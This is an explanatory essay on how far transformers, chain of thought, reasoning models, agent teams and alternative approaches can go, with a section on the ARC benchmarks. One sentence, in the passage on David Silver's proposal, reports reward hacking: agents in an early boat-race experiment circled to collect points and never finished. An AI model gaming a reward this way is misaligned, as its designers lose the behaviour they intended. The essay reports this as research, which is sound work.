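A chain of thought lets a transformer do calculations with more sequential steps than its layers can handle in one pass, without any change in architecture. To track the order of items through a series of swaps, for example, the model can write the new order after each swap and read it back before applying the next.

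Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on the five-object problem in three ways. The first set had to give an object's final position directly, and most were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. The second set wrote out each intermediate order and solved the problem. A chain of thought also gives a model more information during training, so the third set had to predict the same intermediate orders but could not read them back. These models did far worse than the second set, which shows that reading the steps back made the difference, as the theory predicts.

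How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. The table combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), work by Li and colleagues, and the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
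| About n | Also any tracking problem with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five balls |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The last two rows rest on a proof that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a small set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A transformer cannot store the tape inside its layers, so each token it writes records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To recover the symbol now under the head, attention adds up the past movements to get the head's position, then finds the last time the head was there and reads the symbol written at that step.

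These proofs assume slightly idealised forms of attention and a model that can write for as long as it needs to. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that extends the last row to the form of attention used in practice.

Writing out intermediate steps takes time. A million swaps need about a million written steps, while a deep enough network could combine them in pairs in twenty rounds. In a standard transformer, each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the length. For harder problems, the number of steps can grow as a high power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) think running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

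Looped transformers instead run the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token, so their depth can grow with the input while the number of parameters stays fixed. According to the 2025 paper, about log n repetitions are enough to track the five balls or to determine whether a path connects two points in a network. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can do whatever a chain of thought does, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps, provided that the model always picks its most probable token. But if another widely held conjecture is true, about log n repetitions are too few for some problems that an ordinary computer solves easily, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit.

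### Parallel training and its price

In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that the parallelism that made transformers easy to scale also limits them. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, so thousands of chips can share the work. But any computation that finishes in a fixed number of parallel rounds is shallow, and Merrill and Sabharwal conjectured that every equally parallel architecture has similar limits.

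Recurrent networks, such as the LSTMs that Kaplan's group tested, can track the five balls through any number of swaps because they update a running summary after each one. But Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues note in *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) that training these networks is hard to run in parallel, and that the summary has a fixed size however long the text is. State-space models, a newer alternative, also carry a running summary but can be trained in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that the versions they studied are also limited to TC⁰, which fits the conjecture.

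On this view, developers gave up some expressive power in a single pass so that they could train on far more data, and chain of thought later restored that power when the model runs. Chain of thought is a change in the algorithm, since the algorithm includes how a trained model runs. It also gave developers a new use for compute, because a model that writes more steps can solve problems that no amount of pretraining would let it solve in one pass.

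Some proofs that no faster substitute can fully replace attention assume a strong form of the exponential time hypothesis. A claimed disproof of the ordinary form, if correct, would also disprove the strong form these proofs rely on. The results about TC⁰ do not depend on the hypothesis.

### Maps inside trained models

Experiments can test what a model learns to represent. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games of the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The trained model predicted an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

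The group then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the language model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong on less than 2% of squares, against about 26% when the numbers came from an untrained model. The group also changed the internal numbers so that the probe read a disc as the other colour. The language model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so its predictions depended on the board information that the probe had detected.

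The Othello result counts against the view that predicting the next token produces only surface patterns. But Othello is a small domain with exact rules, and millions of random games cover it thoroughly.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always gave valid directions. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's directions, it included streets that do not and could not exist, some of them running over the top of others. When they closed 1% of the streets, forcing the model to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

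Predicting common routes doesn't require a correct map, so training did little to favour one, and a test of ordinary directions would not have revealed the bad map. But models trained on random routes formed more accurate maps than models with the same architecture trained on efficient routes, so the failure does not show that transformers cannot form a good map. Random routes include places and turns that a sensible driver would avoid, so they contain more of the information that a map requires. An advocate of scaling can say that the first models needed better coverage, though a critic can reply that a person who knows the street map can handle a closed road without having practised on random routes.

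### The same output from different internals

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that the training procedure itself tends to produce poor representations. Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations. Each picture is the output of a small network that calculates a colour for every point. Kumar's group chose pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and used the standard training method to teach networks with the same architecture as the originals to draw them.

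The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures but worked differently. In the bred skull network, changing one weight could open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. Changing weights in the trained network mostly distorted the whole picture. Kumar's group calls the second pattern a fractured entangled representation, because it splits a single idea into unconnected pieces and mixes unrelated ideas. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, and that it would make them worse at generalising, inventing things and learning further.

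This is still a hypothesis for large models. The evidence is three pictures, chosen from those people found interesting enough to keep breeding. Representing the mouth separately also doesn't help a network that only has to draw one skull, but it does help a model trained on millions of faces with open and closed mouths.

The comparison shows that two networks can share an architecture and an output and still represent things very differently. Loss measures only output, so it would be the same for both. If the hypothesis holds for language models, their flawed representations would come from the training procedure, which is part of the algorithm but not of the architecture. Bigger models would then help only if scale also fixed those representations.

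### A rule with one case missing

Critics often say that trained models only interpolate, meaning they judge a new case by its similarity to cases they have seen. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) presents a test in which judging by similarity always gives the wrong answer.

Gray used a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the main test, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. A small two-layer transformer learned to predict how the rows change, but Gray removed one entry from the training signal, so the model got no correction wherever that pattern occurred.

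Suppose the missing pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The most similar patterns are 110, 101 and 011, and the answer for all of them is 0, so any method that copies the nearest examples gets it wrong. Training still provides indirect evidence about the missing entry, because the model predicts four time steps in a row. A wrong value at one step leads to wrong values in neighbouring cells at the next, where the model does get corrections.

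After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing entry. Gray then trained models for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In a wider automaton with 32 patterns, 8 of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7% on the hidden patterns. When the models predicted only one step at a time, none succeeded, and accuracy was 63.1%, about the same as always guessing the same value.

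The paper's title overstates this result. The model saw seven of the eight entries, and the training data logically determined the eighth, since an equation solver could work it out from two consecutive time steps. The model completed a rule from indirect evidence rather than inventing one. Even so, the experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, and it supports scaling a little, because more training turned most of the failures into successes. The result also depended heavily on the training procedure, since the same architecture failed every time when its training did not connect one step with the next.

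Gray got a similar result with a task closer to language modelling. The model computed pairs of operations on numbers, and one pair never appeared in training. Accuracy on that pair roughly halved when the model did not write out the intermediate results. Neither task shows how often large language models do this with ordinary text.

### Systems with notes and tools

Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, told the newsletter Transformer that a language model is like a net that always has some small holes, however densely it is woven, and that the model's fixed architecture and weights prevent truly new ideas. The theorems about chain of thought count against the claim about fixed weights. A computer's processor is also fixed, but it can run programs that nobody had thought of when it was made. Similarly, a transformer that can write and reread unlimited notes can in principle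 run any program, including one that learns from experience and keeps what it learns in the notes.

This reply holds only in principle, because the theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people designed the chain of thought and the models learned to imitate it. Reasoning models instead learn their steps by trial and reward, and no theorem guarantees that they will find good ones.

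Errors also accumulate over a long chain of steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time. The amount of text a model can take in, including its own notes, is also limited. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example, and a system that needs more has to store text elsewhere and retrieve the right part.

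Tools remove some of these problems. A model that can run code doesn't have to track a million swaps itself, because a short program can do it exactly and almost instantly. The model still has to recognise the problem and write the right program.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that, for models without tools, the number of layers and the width still set a depth of reasoning beyond which accuracy collapses, whatever the training. Guo reports depths between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures. Further training on ideal solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. If the claim covers models that write down every step, it is hard to reconcile with the proofs that such models can carry out arbitrarily long calculations exactly. The measurements could still describe how far present training falls short of what the architecture allows. Guo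 recommends tools as the way past the limit, so even on this account the limit applies to the model alone and not to a system that gives it tools.

Notes and tools help less when a model's representation is faulty. A model that has learned a wrong street map will write down wrong directions. It could look up a real map, but only if it detected that it needed one. That requires some representation of its own reliability, which critics of scaling say present systems lack. None of the theorems here shows that a transformer cannot express such a self-model, so critics who say the algorithm rules one out need evidence about what training produces.

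## Reasoning models and the turn from larger pretraining runs, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, people close to the leading laboratories began to say that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller gains than they had hoped. Marcus reports that the investor Marc Andreessen described current models as "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told an audience that scaling laws are not laws of physics. By December, according to a passage that Willison (2024) posted on his blog, the dominant story was that scaling up models was dead and that letting them think for longer was the way forward.

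OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, in September. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The company also continued with pretraining, and in February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which had used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4. In OpenAI's own tests on AIME, the larger pretraining run helped a good deal, but training for reasoning helped far more. GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems, GPT-4.5 solved 37%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%.

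### How a reasoning model learns

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known results or code with tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version of the training loop in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1:

1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought. Random sampling makes them differ.
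2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that every token in an above-average solution becomes more likely and every token in a below-average one becomes less likely.
5. The updated model tries the next problems.

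If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without showing it any human-written reasoning. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps because solutions that did so earned more reward.

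### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Reinforcement learning was then much cheaper than pretraining. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Questions about the Future of AI*, cites a remark by Dario Amodei that laboratories were spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning, compared with hundreds of millions on the base model. If the base model cost $200 million, ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total cost by about 4%, while a tenfold larger pretraining run would add $1.8 billion.

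The size of the base model also matters, because the model has to write a huge number of solutions during training. A model a tenth of the size can write about ten times as many with the same compute. OpenAI could have trained a model as large as GPT-4.5 this way, but it would have taken more chips and more time while competitors were releasing models every few months. A smaller model also costs less to run. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5.

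Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still the better model, so training compute alone does not determine how capable a model is. Epoch AI thought compute still mattered, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once further gains from reinforcement learning required more compute.

### More scaling or a new algorithm

There are three arguments for calling reasoning models a new algorithm. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, whereas pretraining rewards it for predicting what somebody wrote. Second, the chain of thought lets a transformer carry out calculations that it cannot do in a single pass. Third, the improvement came with hardly any extra training compute, so more training compute cannot explain it.

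People who see reasoning models as more scaling can point out that the methods behind them already existed. Ronald Williams published the basic rule for making rewarded outputs more likely in 1992, and researchers at Google showed in 2022 that large models solve more problems when they write out their steps. The missing part was a base model good enough to solve hard problems occasionally. After large-scale reinforcement learning at DeepSeek, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on the AIME mathematics exam, while R1-Zero, with 671 billion, scored 71%.

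Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) supported this reading by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Later that year, however, a group at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied problems enabled a model to solve some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt.

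Reasoning models were a change of algorithm, since both the training procedure and the way the model runs changed. But they depended on earlier scaling and gave developers two new ways to use compute. The change refutes the claim that the field needed only larger pretraining runs, but it gives little support to critics who blame the transformer, because the architecture stayed the same.

Marcus objected in February 2025 that developers were demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and code because they can generate checked data in bulk there, and that the open-ended world is different. He has been partly right. According to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (August 2026), much work on extending reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks had not produced large gains, and models still showed worse judgement than an intern in many parts of software engineering.

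### What the new kinds of compute buy

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI, used charts that OpenAI had published to estimate how much its models gained from more compute. Running o1 with 100 times as much inference compute raised its score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A chart for o3, the next model, fits this estimate, as its score rose from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

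Ord's rule is that compute for reinforcement learning must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as compute for inference to produce the same gain, so tripling inference compute is worth about a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimated, more roughly, that matching one such step would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

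Developers could afford those rates while they were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. By July 2025, a chart from xAI showed Grok 4 using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that most further progress from compute would come from inference, which the developer or customer has to pay for every time the model runs. He also described the scaling law for pretraining to 80,000 Hours as a pretty bad relationship.

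Ord's figures come mostly from one exam and one company, which had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts. They also describe particular training methods, and a better method could gain more from the same increase in compute. Other people dispute his premise that pretraining had stalled, pointing out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of fixing real software faults. Ord replied that OpenAI had barely promoted the model and soon withdrew it. He added that prediction error can keep falling without a model becoming more useful, as it would if a model that had read Wikipedia went on to read more and more nursery rhymes.

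Events since then count somewhat against his forecast. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credited OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 mainly to a very powerful new model rather than to the number of copies the company ran. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that model's strength came from more compute and how much from better methods.

### Apple's puzzles

In "The Illusion of Thinking", published in June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

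On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about eight disks, even when the models had tokens left. Near that point, the models' chains of thought got shorter as the puzzles got harder. Telling the models the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

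Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy published a reply within days, with the model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models were scored as failing when they didn't solve them. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one that worked.

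The first point is a plain error in the study. The second explains only some of the failures. At about ten tokens a move, 15 disks need over 300,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000, but ten disks need only about 10,000. The accumulation of small errors better explains the failures on smaller puzzles. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will complete the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. But accumulated errors don't explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

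Cognizant's system, MAKER, reduces errors by voting. It asks each copy of a model for only one move, and polls more copies on that move until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent and there is only one possible wrong answer. With a required lead of four, the wrong answer would win about once in a hundred million moves, and the chance of finishing a million moves without an error would be about 99%. Cognizant reports that MAKER completed a task of over a million steps without an error.

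MAKER shows that the collapse in Apple's study was not a fixed limit of the models, because repeated sampling removed it. Letting the model write code also removed it. MAKER does not show that a model can plan a million steps, since engineers chose how to split the task. Apple's study is weak evidence that reasoning models do not reason, though it is good evidence that a reasoning model working alone is unreliable over long sequences.

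### Many agents in parallel

By 2026, developers were also running many copies of a model at once as agents, which use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. Some economic forecasts rely on this working well. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume in one economic model that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as many papers, and Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

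In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He noted that OpenAI's researchers were using 124 times as many tokens each but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. A shortage of chips for the experiments may explain part of this gap, but if the relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. In October, Naam argued that agents working in parallel make many tasks faster but add little ability on harder problems. In the clearest data he found on larger teams, each tenfold increase in the number of agents brought at best the same gain as the previous increase, and often a smaller gain.

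Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this view. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. Teams of 100 were far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up given more time. The same article reports Ord's estimate that a team's speed grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A hundred agents would then finish a task 10 to 25 times faster than one, using 4 to 10 times as much compute. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests on reasoning questions in which a single agent, given as much compute as a team, nearly always did at least as well. Teams did better when the researchers corrupted the text.

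The most famous case doesn't settle how much using many agents helps. Laurence reports in *OpenAI aurait résolu un problème mathématique vieux de 90 ans* that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. But *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent. Brown said he would not give even 10% of the credit to using many agents, and he thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Still, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do about a century of work for one agent. If a single agent needed even a hundredth of that, it would take a year, so in practice speed can determine whether a system solves a problem at all.

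Other experiments suggest that teams add more than speed. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild large programs from scratch within six hours, with no manager assigning the work. On the five hardest tasks, the software passed 19.3% of checks with one agent and 28.8% with 128. On one of the programs, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. These gains are real but required many more agents, and because of the six-hour limit, we can't tell whether one agent would have caught up later.

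*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly filled that gap in November. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours, also 12 agent-hours in total, averaged over five points more than a single agent.

They also explain why larger teams stop helping. If a scoring program can pick the best of N independent attempts, the expected best score is approximately

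μ + σ√(2 ln N)

where μ is the average score of an attempt and σ is its standard deviation. A hundred lone agents give a large N but a low average. One team of 100 gives a higher average but only one attempt. With the same 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat the lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat the single large team on all four tasks where the group tried one. On a task of writing a formal mathematical proof, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 55.

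Naam is right about diminishing returns, but he separates speed from ability too sharply. How much a given number of agents achieves depends on how they work together, which is part of the algorithm. Developers may not have to design that part by hand. Wang and colleagues found that appointing one agent as manager made teams perform worse. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick describes agents learning to organise themselves as another instance of Sutton's bitter lesson.

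### Proposals for a different approach

Yann LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, wants systems to predict in an abstract space rather than predict words or pixels. In his design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), one network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, another does the same for a hidden part, and a third predicts the second list from the first. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual lists. The system can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The networks could also make prediction trivial by producing the same list for every video. Meta's versions discourage this by making the second network a slowly changing average of the first.

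Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video in 2025 and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot. To move an object, the system predicts the abstract result of each possible action, and the robot takes the action whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. It achieved this with little robot data, but the tasks were short. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers and improved with more video, so LeCun's disagreement is mainly about what a network should learn to predict.

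David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, wants systems to learn from their own experience without imitating people. His example is AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search used the network to find better moves, and training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final results. Repeating this produced play stronger than Stockfish, then the leading chess program.

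Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet, according to Transformer. Games offer exact rules, easily repeated practice and an undisputed winner, all of which most real-life tasks lack. Agents can also earn rewards without doing what their designers intended. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat race drove in circles collecting points and never finished. R1-Zero is the language model closest to Silver's proposal, but it learned from human text before it began to practise.

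A third group combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates explicit facts and rules. Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, wants a language model to work with a graph of concepts that can change after training. The company demonstrated its approach with a design for a strong, flexible and light sheet based on a butterfly's wing. The writer and editor at the publication Transformer got a similar design from an ordinary language model, so the demonstration proves little.

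DeepMind's AlphaGeometry gave better evidence for hybrids in 2024. A symbolic program made deductions from a geometry problem, and when those didn't solve it, a language model added a point or line. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program solved 10. But in July 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine.

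The last proposal is continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its parameters after release. Present systems mostly imitate this, as Pathways AI describes, by saving notes in text files and putting the relevant ones into the model's input. Changing the parameters themselves would let a model learn a job over months, but training on new material tends to damage what a network learned before. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tried a method in which a model writes its own study material from a new passage and then trains on it. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. Over a series of such updates, however, it increasingly forgot the earlier passages.

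None of the four has yet produced a general system that competes with the best language models. Three of them could become parts of such models, as reinforcement learning already has. That would vindicate critics who say current methods are incomplete, but not those who expect the field to start over.

### What researchers expect

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create AlexNet, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said in November 2025 that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He argued that models generalise much worse than people, and did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, but sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still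 missing. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

Surveys have found wider doubt that scaling is enough. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers whether "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, given the compute and data that could exist this century. Only 17% of 327 active researchers agreed, though respondents had guessed on average that 47% would.

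The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published another survey in March 2025, with 475 respondents, about two thirds of them from universities. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Both surveys came before the strongest results from reasoning models. The second survey also did not define "current AI approaches", so a respondent who took the phrase to mean only larger pretraining runs could answer "very unlikely" and still expect reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought to produce AGI.

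## Tests meant to separate intelligence from skill, 2019 to 2026

If scaling adds only skills and knowledge, large models should fail a test that gives them nothing to recall. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the best-known test of this kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. People have to learn chess using abilities that also work on other tasks, whereas a chess program may play well without any such abilities.

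### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If we leave out a weight for how much each task matters, his formula is roughly:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful information about a task that a system has before it starts. Experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest one that fits the practice examples, given what the system already knows. Chollet measures all three relative to the information in the shortest program that solves the task.

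Suppose three systems become equally skilled at a task, and each is scored by dividing the task's difficulty for that system by the sum of its priors and experience. For the first two, the difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.1. One needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs experience of 0.9 and scores 0.5. Engineers build most of the solution into the third system, so it has priors of 0.9 and needs experience of only 0.1. Because little remains for it to work out, the task's difficulty for it might be 0.05, which would give it a score of 0.05.

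Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The definition penalizes scaling less than it seems to. Only information relevant to the task counts as a prior, so a model trained on the whole internet is penalized little for knowledge that doesn't help. The formula leaves out compute, though Chollet mentions that others could add it. A system that goes through a billion ideas before answering can therefore count as highly intelligent if it needed few examples.

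### The puzzles

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, with one grid in each pair showing the pattern before a change and the other showing it after. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. Each puzzle is unique, and developers never see the private set of puzzles.

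In one of his examples, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. A simplified version with a single row of cells could look like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R · · · B | · · · R R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R · | B R · · · |
| Test | · R R R · B · | ? |

In both examples, red moves until it touches blue, so the answer to the test is · · R R B ·. The rule "move red three cells to the right" fits only the first example, because red moves two cells to the left in the second. To find the answer, a solver has to treat adjacent red cells as one object and notice that contact determines where the object stops.

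There are now three versions of the benchmark. The table compares an early score on each with a later one.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Infer a rule from examples | Infer several interacting rules | Learn an unexplained game by playing it |
| Time people need | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | Usually a few minutes |
| Early score | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
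| Later score | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

### Five years on the first version

The program that won the 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024.

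In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The preview cost roughly $2,000 per puzzle, according to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview with Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Chollet. Chollet wrote at the time that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, and that giving GPT-4 more compute would not have produced this result. He did not consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

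Systems do not always need that much compute to score highly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that answer without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. By then, the largest pretraining runs were hundreds of times larger than GPT-3's. This is good evidence that larger pretraining runs alone would not have solved these puzzles within any affordable budget.

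The scores don't show that such models can only memorise and interpolate, which is the foundation's explanation for the failure. A model that answers at once may also fail because it has few steps in which to calculate, and Gray's small transformers completed a rule in a case where interpolation gives the wrong answer.

### Practising for the second version

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles but made them require several steps of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve them. It now believes that developers of the leading models, deliberately or not, trained them on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. Millions of practice puzzles could cover enough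 of the possibilities that most hidden test puzzles resemble one the model has seen.

The foundation's evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. So the model had learned from ARC material. But that material has been online since 2019, so the result doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles.

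The 2025 competition gives better evidence that targeted practice works. Nvidia's team won with 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters that it trained on artificial puzzles and then on the examples in each test puzzle. Its score was eight times o3's from earlier in the year, though on a different hidden set of puzzles. The Decoder attributes the near-perfect scores on the first two versions of the test largely to better software around the models.

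### Learning a game without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to practise for. It published 25 easy demonstration games and kept private 110 others with mostly different mechanics. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

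Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for use only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

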